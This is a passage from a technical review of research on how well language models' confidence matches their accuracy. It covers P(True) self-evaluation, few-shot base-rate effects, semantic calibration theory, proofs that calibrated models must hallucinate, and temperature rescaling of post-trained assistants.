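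Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models that reasoned before answering. Accuracy fell by 30 to 50% when "none of the above" was the correct answer, but including it as a wrong option did little harm. They also finetuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on questions with this option. Where "none of the above" was right, the finetuned model scored 57.7%, compared with 28.5% for a version trained on ordinary questions. Where it was wrong, the model scored 54.7%, compared with 64.1% for the other version. Some of the improvement therefore came from choosing "none of the above" more often, which suggests that the original failure was partly a bias against it.

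Commercial systems built to return probabilities over a list of choices have a similar problem. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave three of them lists with no correct choice. Two picked something from every list, with an average confidence between 49% and 87%. These are finished products, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining, but it shows that calibration on ordinary multiple choice doesn't necessarily carry over to questions where every option may be wrong.

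### Judging one answer at a time

A True/False question avoids the comparison between options:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Proposed Answer: Venus
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". Kadavath and colleagues first took the proposed answers from existing multiple-choice tests, pairing each correct answer with a random wrong one. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on BIG Bench except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. So the model may be able to assess a single answer even though it failed on "none of the above", but a random wrong option is often easy to reject.

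The researchers then had the models judge their own answers, sampled at temperature 1. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), Lambada (supplying a missing word in a story), GSM8k (mathematical word problems), HumanEval (writing Python functions) and a set of arithmetic problems. Judging its own answers is a harder test for a model, because it is likely to rate its own mistakes as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

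Even so, when the 52-billion-parameter model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was much more likely to be right than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that the ability to check answers improves faster than the ability to produce them.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also points out that P(True) concerns a fact about the world. A model that knows which planet is closest to the Sun can reject "Venus" without any information about its own state, no matter who proposed the answer. Good P(True) estimates are therefore evidence that the base model contains useful information, but not that it has self-knowledge, which the paper's P(IK) experiments tried to measure more directly.

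### What more examples change

P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no examples from the task. Adding examples improved calibration but did little for the AUROC.

The elicitation hypothesis predicts this pattern. If the examples had taught the models to recognise wrong answers, more examples should have raised the AUROC. Instead, the ranking was largely in place already, and the examples corrected the scale, as they would for forecaster C. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the calibration of GPT-3's stated percentages after 50 examples, because GPT-3 could have achieved that partly by learning success rates.

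Calibration may instead have improved because the few-shot examples showed the model roughly how often answers to that kind of question were right. Kadavath and colleagues drew these examples at random from the test set, so a model could estimate the success rate from their labels. If 4 of 20 examples are labeled True, the estimate is about 20%, with a standard error of 9 percentage points.

Learning this rate would improve calibration without affecting the ranking. Suppose a model starts out assuming that a share $\pi_0$ of answers are right, and the examples change this share to $\pi_1$. If nothing else changes, Bayes' rule turns its log-odds $z$ for each answer into

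$$z' = z + \log\frac{\pi_1}{1-\pi_1} - \log\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}.$$

Changing the assumed share of correct answers multiplies every answer's odds by the same factor, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change. If the share falls from 50% to 20%, the odds shrink to a quarter, so a P(True) of 80% becomes 50%, and 50% becomes 20%.

The prompt used for comparison makes this reading more plausible. The runs described as zero-shot used a fixed prompt with six worked examples, three labelled True and three False. A model that took its base rate from those labels would start at 50%, which is about where P(True) tended to lie, although nearly all the arithmetic answers got more than 50%.

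Moving from this fixed prompt to 20 examples simultaneously changed the number of examples, their similarity to the test questions, and the share labelled True. A prompt with 20 examples from the test task, half of them labelled True whatever the model's success rate, would separate these effects. If calibration improved just as much, the base rate could not be the explanation. A shift in the base rate also can't spread out probabilities that are bunched together in log-odds, so if the examples spread them out, they provided more information than a success rate.

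Work on other classification tasks also shows that labels in the prompt can affect a model's predictions for reasons largely unrelated to which answer is right. *Calibrate to Discriminate* (2024) cites an earlier finding that showing a model the possible labels, the kind of input and the format can matter more than labelling the examples correctly. In its own tests, averaged over five datasets, some models were about as accurate at low confidence as at high confidence, both with no examples and with ten. Adding examples evidently doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will help distinguish right answers from wrong ones when it didn't without them.

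*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested prompts with a single example, in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The example's label affected how closely the model's mix of predictions matched the true mix. But Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 matched the true mix more closely on one of the datasets with no example than with any single example, and Mistral was largely unaffected. A model may therefore respond to the base rate in its prompt without estimating that rate well.

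On both readings of Kadavath and colleagues' result, the base model mostly had the ranking before it saw the 20 examples. The readings differ on whether it also had a usable estimate of its overall success rate. If the examples had to supply that rate, the calibrated probabilities combined information the model already had about individual answers with new information about its average success.

### Showing the model five of its own answers

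Kadavath and colleagues also tried showing the model five of its own sampled answers to a question, described as brainstormed ideas, before asking whether one of them is true. This clearly improved self-evaluation on the short-answer tasks. It helped less on HumanEval and GSM8k, where the answers are whole programs or worked solutions. Combined with 20 examples, this prompt gave the best Brier score on every task.

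The paper suggests that considering other possibilities helps a model assess the one in question. A simpler explanation is that the model counts how many samples match the proposed answer. If three of the five samples agree, the model has evidence that its answer distribution is concentrated, which is what semantic confidence measures from outside the model. The fixed prompt demonstrates this rule, since the proposed answer appears three times among the five ideas in its three True examples and once in its three False examples. Counting would also explain the smaller gain on long answers, because two correct programs seldom match word for word.

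Under either explanation, the model did better when the prompt included its own samples than when it included only one answer. Without the samples, P(True) did not fully use the information in the model's answer distribution. This counts against the strong claim that a base model already has a complete summary of its uncertainty available whenever it judges an answer.

### Why Kapoor and colleagues found prompting inadequate

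Kapoor and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion two years later. They removed the options from MMLU, so that models had to write their own answers, and tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. They used one prompt to ask whether the answer was true or false and another to ask for confidence as a percentage. Both prompts gave poorly calibrated confidence, and the calibration error did not fall as the models became more accurate. The AUROC rose slightly with accuracy, but the best prompted model still had a much lower AUROC than the worst of the models they had finetuned to estimate confidence.

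Kapoor and colleagues found poor calibration when they prompted models for confidence without giving examples. Kadavath and colleagues also found poor calibration without examples from the task, so the two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. They also agree on multiple choice, where Kapoor and colleagues found that the probability of the top option became a better guide to correctness in more capable models. On open questions, a measure based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens showed no such trend. Kapoor and colleagues pooled base and instruction-tuned models, so their results don't show how well base models do on their own.

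Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to doubt that prompting alone will produce good calibration. A base model learns to imitate human writing, and most people are badly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, so even a perfect imitation of their stated confidence would be badly calibrated. The argument applies most directly to confidence written as a percentage, and less to the probability a model assigns to each answer letter in a multiple-choice question, which doesn't depend on how people describe their confidence.

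### Current open base models

Most base models are partly calibrated, according to measurements from 2026 that separate them from instruction-tuned models. Their answer probabilities on multiple choice are usually well calibrated, but the calibration of P(True) varies widely between models, and the percentages they write are poorly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared these three measures on MMLU, with no worked examples in the prompt. For P(True) and the written percentage, they asked about each of the four options in turn. The table gives their results for base models. The last row, which is not from their paper, shows what a forecaster would score by always saying 25%.

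| Base model | Answer probability: calibration error | P(True): calibration error | P(True): Brier score | Stated percentage: calibration error | Stated percentage: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.193 | 0.348 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.173 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.173 | 0.454 | 0.418 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.142 | 0.404 | 0.338 |
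| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.188 | 0.456 | 0.393 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.180 | 0.521 | 0.447 |
| Constant 25% | – | 0 | 0.188 | 0 | 0.188 |

Gemma 3 4B has the lowest calibration error for P(True), yet its Brier score is no better than the constant's. It resembles forecaster A, who is calibrated but cannot tell one answer from another. Qwen3 4B has a calibration error eight times as large, but correcting its bins would bring its Brier score down to 0.147 or less, so its P(True) contains much more information. Llama 3.1 70B is well calibrated and informative without any examples, so a base model doesn't always need them to put its probabilities on the right scale. However, the options here came from the test, not from the model.

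The stated percentages look much worse. Only a quarter of the options are right, so underconfidence alone could produce a calibration error of at most 0.25. Five of the six models exceed that, so they must be overconfident. After the same correction, only Llama 3.1 70B is certain to score far below the constant, at 0.111 or less. Qwen3 30B's corrected error is at most 0.124 for P(True) and at most 0.175 for the percentages. Because these are upper limits, they don't prove that P(True) holds more information, but they are consistent with the model having a signal that it doesn't express in its stated percentages. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not vary the number of examples, so their results don't show whether 20 graded answers would correct the percentages.

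The instruction-tuned versions were less well calibrated in the chat format they were trained on. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.11 to 0.42 for answer probability, 0.11 to 0.65 for P(True) and 0.41 to 0.71 for stated percentages. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) also found that instruction-tuned models answering scientific questions kept to a few high percentages, which were unrelated to their accuracy.

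Other measurements of answer probability mostly agree. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 base models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, along with their instruction-tuned versions, using two examples in the prompt. On about 420 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, every model had a calibration error of about 0.1 or less on at least one measure of uncertainty. This is a generous standard, since the paper tried many measures and the best one differed between models. Several measures also did well when the models wrote their own answers.

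On open questions, the choice of dataset can determine whether a base model appears well calibrated. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the average probability of an answer's tokens as the confidence in that answer, and found base models from three families well calibrated on TriviaQA. When it used base models to score the answers of instruction-tuned models, the calibration error was 0.03 to 0.11 on TriviaQA but 0.23 to 0.32 on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. Average token probability doesn't directly estimate the chance that an answer is right, so it may match accuracy on one dataset but not on another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that confidence taken from Qwen3 base models did worse than agreement among 100 samples on every dataset it used.

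Base models can be badly calibrated even when they choose from a fixed set of labels. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested whether models could identify what a user wanted without being given examples, and estimated their confidence from the text they generated. The calibration error was 0.17 for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. These errors are far larger than those for lettered answers on MMLU, although the measure of confidence was approximate.

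The benefit of model size for calibration is also less clear than in 2022. In the table, the larger model has the lower answer-probability error in the Llama and Qwen families, but not in Gemma. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) warned in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* that size helps only while accuracy is still rising. In their finetuned T5 and RoBERTa models, confidence in wrong answers kept growing with scale, and calibration worsened once accuracy levelled off.

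*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found no consistent effect of size on how well self-evaluation ranks answers, in models ranging from Ministral-3-3B to GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as accurate as Ministral-3-3B, but the smaller model ranked its own answers better on two of the datasets. Small models may still be worse judges, because each model judged only its own answers, and Kadavath and colleagues showed in their cross-comparison that a weaker model's answers are easier to judge.

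*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct recent claim that self-evaluation predates finetuning. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B-Base a few examples and had it predict the marks that another model, GPT-5.4, would give its answers for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its predictions scored 0.70 on the benchmark where its answers earned the best marks, and about 0.5 on the two where they earned lower marks. It did much better than random guessing, but so would a model that always predicted typical marks. A model that habitually gave itself high marks would also agree most with GPT-5.4 where its answers earned the best marks, and the paper reports that Qwen's predictions were often overconfident.

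## Why would training on the next token produce calibrated answers?

Pretraining adjusts a model to predict text, without any grading of its answers as right or wrong. Calibration on lettered multiple-choice questions is not very surprising, because the letter is a next token. Calibration on open questions is harder to explain, because one answer can have many wordings. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on open questions by a measure called semantic confidence, which is the share of a model's sampled answers that have the most common meaning.

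They argue that a miscalibrated model predicts text less well than it could, and that pretraining should remove any miscalibration the model can easily correct. They think the correction is easy when the model can predict its own answers before it starts writing. They have fully proved one step of this argument and parts of the others.

The theory treats the language model as an ordinary classifier that predicts the most probable meaning, and the semantic confidence is the probability it gives that meaning. Only the probability of this top answer has to be calibrated. If a model gives 70% to Canberra, 20% to Sydney and 10% to Melbourne, the last two figures need not be accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect calibration across the whole distribution, because it would require too many corrections for a model to learn efficiently.

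### What miscalibration costs

Suppose that on a certain group of questions a model has a semantic confidence of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Counting only whether the answer has the top meaning, the loss on these questions is

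$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.696.$$

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would be

$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.673.$$

The improvement is 0.023 nats per question (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Wording doesn't affect this figure, because the correction scales every phrasing of the top answer by one factor and all other answers by a different factor.

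The reduction in loss from correcting miscalibration shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. For a model that is 61% confident and 60% accurate, correcting the gap would reduce the loss by only 0.0002 nats, about a hundredth of the reduction from correcting a ten-point gap. So even if the theory is right, we should expect small calibration errors to survive pretraining.

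Nakkiran and colleagues generalize this example. They consider all corrections that multiply the probability of every string with the top meaning by $e^{\tau(c)}$ and then rescale the distribution to sum to 1. Here $c$ is the semantic confidence, and $\tau$ can be any function with values between −1 and 1. In the example, $e^{\tau}$ is 0.643, which turns odds of 7 to 3 into 6 to 4. A model is locally loss-optimal if no such correction would reduce its loss. They prove in Theorem 7 that a model is perfectly calibrated in semantic confidence exactly when it is locally loss-optimal.

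The main idea of the proof fits in one line. If $a(c)$ is the accuracy on questions with confidence $c$, and the correction is applied with a small strength $\varepsilon$, the loss changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c-a(c))\bigr].$$

If confidence equals accuracy at every level, this rate is zero for every $\tau$. If they differ at some level, a suitable $\tau$ makes the rate negative, so a small correction reduces the loss. Because the loss is convex in the size of the correction, a large correction can't help where a small one doesn't. A more general version of the theorem shows that a model close to calibrated is also close to loss-optimal, and vice versa.

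### Which corrections pretraining can make

Theorem 7 applies to any model, including a badly calibrated one, and does not show that training will reach the optimum. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore assume that no correction a base model could easily learn would reduce its loss by much. They argue informally that a long training run should find any easy way to reduce the loss. They also cite a 2024 theorem by Błasiok and colleagues, which shows that if small networks can express a set of corrections, minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks produces a model that those corrections cannot improve. The argument and the theorem make the assumption plausible but do not prove it for language models trained by gradient descent.

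The assumption may also explain why language models differ from image classifiers, which Guo and colleagues found to be overconfident. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises. Developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training while the held-out loss gets worse, so their networks can end up far from the optimum.

The remaining step is to explain when a correction is easy to learn. The correction applies to whole answers, but a language model can only change the probability of the next token. Suppose a model begins its answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" with one of three tokens, and 70% of its answers name Canberra. To lower this to 60%, it has to change the probabilities of those three tokens as follows:

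| First token | Original probability | Chance that the answer will be Canberra | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 40% | 100% | 34% |
| "The" | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| "Sydney" | 10% | 0% | 13% |

Making these changes requires the figures in the third column, which describe where each beginning is likely to lead. It also requires the overall figure of 70%, because the size of the correction depends on it. In general, the new probability of a token is proportional to

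$$p\,\bigl(1-g+e^{\tau}g\bigr),$$

where $p$ is its old probability and $g$ is the chance that the answer will have the top meaning if that token comes next.

Theorem 10 proves that if the model has access to these chances at every point in the answer, a small additional circuit can make the correction. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that the correction is then easy to learn. This is a stronger claim than the theorem, because training does not find every small circuit.

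To make their claim testable, they simplify further. They consider only what the model can predict from the question alone, before it generates the first token, and they require it to predict its whole distribution over the meanings of its answers instead of just the top probability. Their main claim is that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to make this prediction. Checking this condition requires no answer key, because the model only has to predict its own answers.

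Strictly, the argument covers only questions drawn from the pretraining distribution. No developer pretrains a model on trivia questions alone, but Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the training text is large and varied enough that models behave as if they had trained on each test set.

### The calibration of direct answers

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. Two of the four datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contain factual questions. Those in SimpleQA were chosen because they were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The other two datasets contain math problems, which are school word problems in GSM8K and mostly competition problems in OpenMathInstruct-2.

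Every prompt included five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a few words, in a full sentence or, on the mathematical sets, after writing out its reasoning. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They used a simple program for short answers and reasoned solutions in mathematics, and a second language model for the rest. With 50 samples, a semantic confidence of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The estimate for any single question is therefore rough, but much of the noise averages out over thousands of questions.

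Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or a sentence. Using a full sentence did not hurt calibration, which fits the theory that calibration depends on whether a model can predict the meaning of its answer, not its phrasing.

Model size made no clear difference to calibration. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were also well calibrated, and more accurate models did not have lower calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple choice, but the theory gives no reason to expect this for semantic confidence. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers are spread widely enough to match its low accuracy.

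In the P(True) experiments, the models could learn from the examples in the prompt how often they themselves would be right. The prompts here also avoid that problem, because their examples showed only questions and correct answers.

A single fixed confidence also cannot explain the results, because a model that is calibrated on both an easy and a hard dataset must be less confident on the hard one. But within a single dataset, a well-calibrated model could still resemble forecaster A, who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

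### Underconfidence after reasoning

Base models were calibrated on both mathematical datasets when they had to answer immediately, but became underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but well under 100% of the samples agreed on it.

Small slips can produce this pattern. If a model has a 2% chance of a slip at each of 25 steps, about 60% of its solutions will contain none. The faulty solutions will scatter over many answers, so the right answer will easily be the most common, with a confidence of only about 60%. That confidence is too low for the answer chosen by vote, but it is accurate for a single sampled solution, which will be right about 60% of the time.

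A model in that position could reduce its loss by much more than the 0.023 nats in the earlier example by moving probability towards its most common answer. The theory has to explain why pretraining has not already made this change. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Nakkiran and colleagues give the intuitive reason that models cannot predict their final answers before they have finished generating them. A model that can't yet predict which answer its reasoning will favour can't shift probability towards that answer from the first token onwards.

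This result supports the theory, but Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that earlier papers had made versions of their predictions, and some had already reported that reasoning harms calibration. Reasoning also changes much else, including the length of the text and the number of points at which random sampling can introduce an error, so the team tested the proposed cause more directly.

### Can a model learn to predict its own answers?

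Nakkiran and colleagues tested this directly on GSM8K, using five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and the three answer styles. For each of the 15 combinations of model and style, they sampled 50 responses to every question and kept only the final answers. They then trained a rank-8 LoRA to produce those answers from the question alone. When the original model had reasoned first, the LoRA version had to produce the answers that reasoning would have reached, including wrong ones, without writing out the reasoning.

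They scored the result on 2,000 held-out questions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the LoRA version's predictions are from the original model's distribution of answers:

$$\text{gap}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log p_{\text{LoRA}}(b\mid x)]}_{\text{loss of the LoRA version}}-\underbrace{H(\text{meanings}\mid x)}_{\text{spread of the original answers}}$$

Here $b$ is the final form of an answer that the original model gave to question $x$. Subtracting the entropy $H$ removes the loss that even a perfect predictor would have because the answers are sampled randomly. A gap of zero means that the LoRA version has learned the distribution of these answers exactly.

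The combinations with small gaps also had small calibration errors. The large gaps and large errors came from the models that reasoned before answering and from the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. That last case involved no reasoning, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the large gaps and errors.

Fifteen points from one model family and one dataset are a small sample, and some of them were bound to fit. When the base model answers in a few words, its output is already the final answer, so the LoRA version only has to keep doing what the base model does, and its gap should be small almost by construction. The full-sentence answers are more informative because the LoRA version has to give the answer on its own, where the base model would have embedded it in a sentence.

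### What "the model knows" means here

Nakkiran and colleagues say informally that a base model is calibrated when it "knows" its distribution of answers. In their theorem, "knows" means that a small circuit added to the model could compute the relevant probabilities, and in their experiment it means that a LoRA correction can easily learn to reproduce the distribution.

Ease of learning is a reasonable definition for explaining calibration, because the question there is what pretraining could have learned. It is much less useful for deciding whether finetuning reveals information or creates it. Under the elicitation hypothesis, the information is present before finetuning, but this definition also counts information that finetuning can easily add. A LoRA correction can create features the base model lacked, and in this test it was trained on 50 sampled answers per question. Its success shows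 that the base model is close to being able to predict its answers, but not that it was already doing so.

Under the theory, a model that can predict its own answers will be calibrated, but a calibrated model need not be able to predict its answers. The LoRA test gives some support for inferring that ability from calibration, since the models that were hardest to train to predict their own answers were also the worst calibrated.

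The calibration measurements describe only the spread of answers over 50 separate runs. If the conjectured steps are right, the network must also have had some estimate of its confidence before the first token of each answer, because pretraining could not have corrected the spread without one. Finetuning could then connect that estimate to a stated percentage. Looking for the estimate in the frozen activations would be a more direct test than finetuning with LoRA.

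The theory gives no reason to expect the percentages a base model writes to be accurate, because the model learns to imitate the confidence of human writers, as Kapoor and colleagues argued. A base model can therefore be calibrated over its sampled answers and still state inaccurate percentages. Nakkiran and colleagues do not cover stated confidence in their theory, and they do not predict that models will be calibrated after reinforcement learning, which uses a different objective.

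### Why a calibrated model still produces falsehoods

A model with calibrated uncertainty can still make things up. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that, for some kinds of fact, a calibrated base model has to produce falsehoods at a predictable rate. Their notion of calibration applies to pieces of information, as semantic calibration does, but it compares how often the model generates a piece of information with how often that information occurs in natural text.

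The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It uses an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If half of the lunch reports in the training text appear only once, about half of future reports will be missing from that text. A calibrated model therefore has to give about half its probability to reports that aren't in its training text. It has no way to distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so almost all of that half goes to falsehoods.

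Under the simplest version of their assumptions, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99%, where $n$ is the number of training documents:

$$\text{rate of falsehoods}\;\ge\;\text{share of facts seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. The result assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one such fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. These conditions are deliberately favourable, to show that falsehoods would arise even then.

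No such bound applies to facts that appear repeatedly in the text or follow from rules. GPT-3's mistakes in the arithmetic experiment therefore need another explanation, such as the model representing the task badly.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". They compare generating answers with the task of judging whether an answer is valid, where half the test cases are valid and half are random errors. If $\mathcal V$ is the set of valid texts and $\mathcal E$ the set of errors, the simplest form of their bound is

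$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misjudgement rate}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta.$$

For the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text, a judge can do no better than chance, so the first term is close to 1. The second is small because each person has 364 wrong birthdays. The error rate can then be low only if $\delta$ is large. $\delta$ measures miscalibration on the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$ each. It is the difference between the total probability of that set under the model and under the training distribution. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is close to 1 if that answer is rare in the training text.

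Kalai and colleagues also give their own argument that pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. If we multiply the probability of every text in that set by a factor $s$ and renormalize, the slope of the loss at $s=1$ has size $\delta$. So whenever $\delta$ isn't zero, some other value of $s$ would reduce the loss. Theorem 7 uses the same kind of reasoning, but here it is applied to a single threshold. It gives a much weaker form of calibration, which even a model that assigned equal probability to every text would satisfy.

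*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper concludes that an aligned model, which should not make such errors, ought to be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text. A model that replied "I don't know" whenever it was unsure would depart from the training distribution, but it could still estimate very accurately whether its own answers were correct.

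These results are compatible with the elicitation hypothesis. A base model with no information about someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 0.3%. Any date it sampled would almost certainly be wrong, but its semantic confidence would be about 0.3%, which matches its accuracy. Something similar happened when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a finished assistant, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Its doubt was visible only in the disagreement between the answers. Kalai and Vempala likewise consider their theorem consistent with evidence that one can detect a model's falsehoods from its probabilities or internal state.

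A model trained on errors that many people repeat may give the same wrong answer every time. *Innovation* (2026), a later paper on Kalai and Vempala's framework, notes that the framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it, and has no separate notion of truth. The theory of semantic calibration has a similar limit, since the loss rewards agreement with the text. Nakkiran and colleagues accordingly say that miscalibration on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, would be consistent with their theory. Kadavath and colleagues found their largest model well calibrated on that dataset, but they used lettered options, which showed the model the correct answer beside the popular one.

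## Does post-training destroy this calibration or only hide it?

The post-trained assistants most people use are often overconfident, even when their base models are well calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, dividing an assistant's raw scores by a single number usually corrects most of the miscalibration, so post-training seems mainly to distort the scale of the confidences. On open-ended questions, one comparison found that an assistant's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than its base model's did. Part of that loss may come from estimating confidence from only a dozen samples.

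### What each answer predicts

If post-training only hides calibration, the assistant should resemble forecaster C, whose ranking was good but whose scale was wrong. Temperature scaling should then correct the scale. With two possible answers, it divides the log-odds by the temperature. For example, a temperature of 2.5 reduces log-odds of 4.6 to 1.84, which lowers the confidence from 99% to 86%. All the log-odds shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of answers by confidence doesn't change, and neither does the AUROC.

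With more than two options, changing the temperature can slightly alter how questions rank by the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives 70% to its top option on one question and 10% to each of three others, while on a second question it gives 65% to one option and 35% to another. At a temperature of 2.5, the first question's top option falls to 42% and the second's to 56%, so the model is now more confident on the second question.

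If post-training destroys calibration, right and wrong answers end up with similar confidences, and no rescaling can separate them again. Rescaling can still lower the calibration error. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right. Raising the temperature can turn each 99% into 60%, which removes the calibration error, but the model still can't rank its answers because they all have the same confidence. Evidence that post-training only hid the calibration must therefore include some sign that the model still tends to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

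### Repairing an assistant with one number

Kadavath and colleagues mainly studied base models, but they also briefly tested an assistant. Anthropic had trained it from the same base models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The assistant's calibration looked very poor, which did not surprise them because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward. Adjusting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

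The paper used the same temperature for every evaluation rather than tuning it to the accuracy on each one. After the correction, options with higher probabilities were right more often, which could not have happened if the model's probabilities did not already rank the options by how likely they were to be right. However, the paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

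A standard result about RLHF helps to explain both the repair and the warning. Many versions of the method maximise the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best possible model under that objective is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$. If the reward happens to rise in proportion to the log-probability that the base model gave the answer, so that $r=c\log\pi_0$, then $\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_0^{\,1+c/\beta}$. Training has then only sharpened the base model's distribution, and a temperature of $1+c/\beta$ restores it exactly. A reward that depends on something else, such as a confident tone or a popular misconception, changes the ranking as well, and no temperature can reverse that.

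Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, used base models to find the right temperature for an assistant without graded answers. They gave the same multiple-choice questions to an assistant and a base model and chose the temperature that brought the assistant's probabilities closest to the base model's.

They used only the questions on which both models chose the same option. Where the models disagree, the base model's probabilities describe the chance that its own answer is right, and the assistant's answer is often better. Including those questions would also push the temperature too high. If the base model gives 40% to the option the assistant chose out of two, no temperature can bring the assistant's probability for that option below 50%, so the closest match is an infinite temperature.

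On medical exam questions from MedMCQA, the method worked after each of three stages of post-training that the Allen Institute for AI had applied to Llama 3.1 8B. The first stage was supervised finetuning, in which the model imitates good responses. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded when a program finds its answer correct.

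| Training after the base model | Calibration error | After rescaling | Brier score | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| + DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| + verifiable rewards | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO raised the calibration error by ten points, but after rescaling, the stages' Brier scores are practically equal. DPO and the final stage therefore seem to have changed the scale of the confidences without removing information. The comparison does not include the base model's Brier score, so it is unclear whether supervised finetuning had already removed some information.

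The method even works when the two models are unrelated. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the base model, Luo and colleagues reduced the calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-4o on MedMCQA from 0.212 to 0.070. The method used only a single number from Gemma, so any ability to separate right answers from wrong ones must have come from GPT-4o.

GPT-4o did have some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its calibration error was 21.2%. If it was overconfident throughout, its error rate was at least that high, because confidence can't go above 100%. It would then have got at most 78.8% of the answers right, and a constant forecast would have a Brier score of at least 0.167 (lower is better). After rescaling, GPT-4o's score was 0.148.

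The method also helped on open-ended questions. Luo and colleagues had models write answers to TruthfulQA and measured their confidence using P(True). Rescaling reduced the calibration error of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 0.310 to 0.052.

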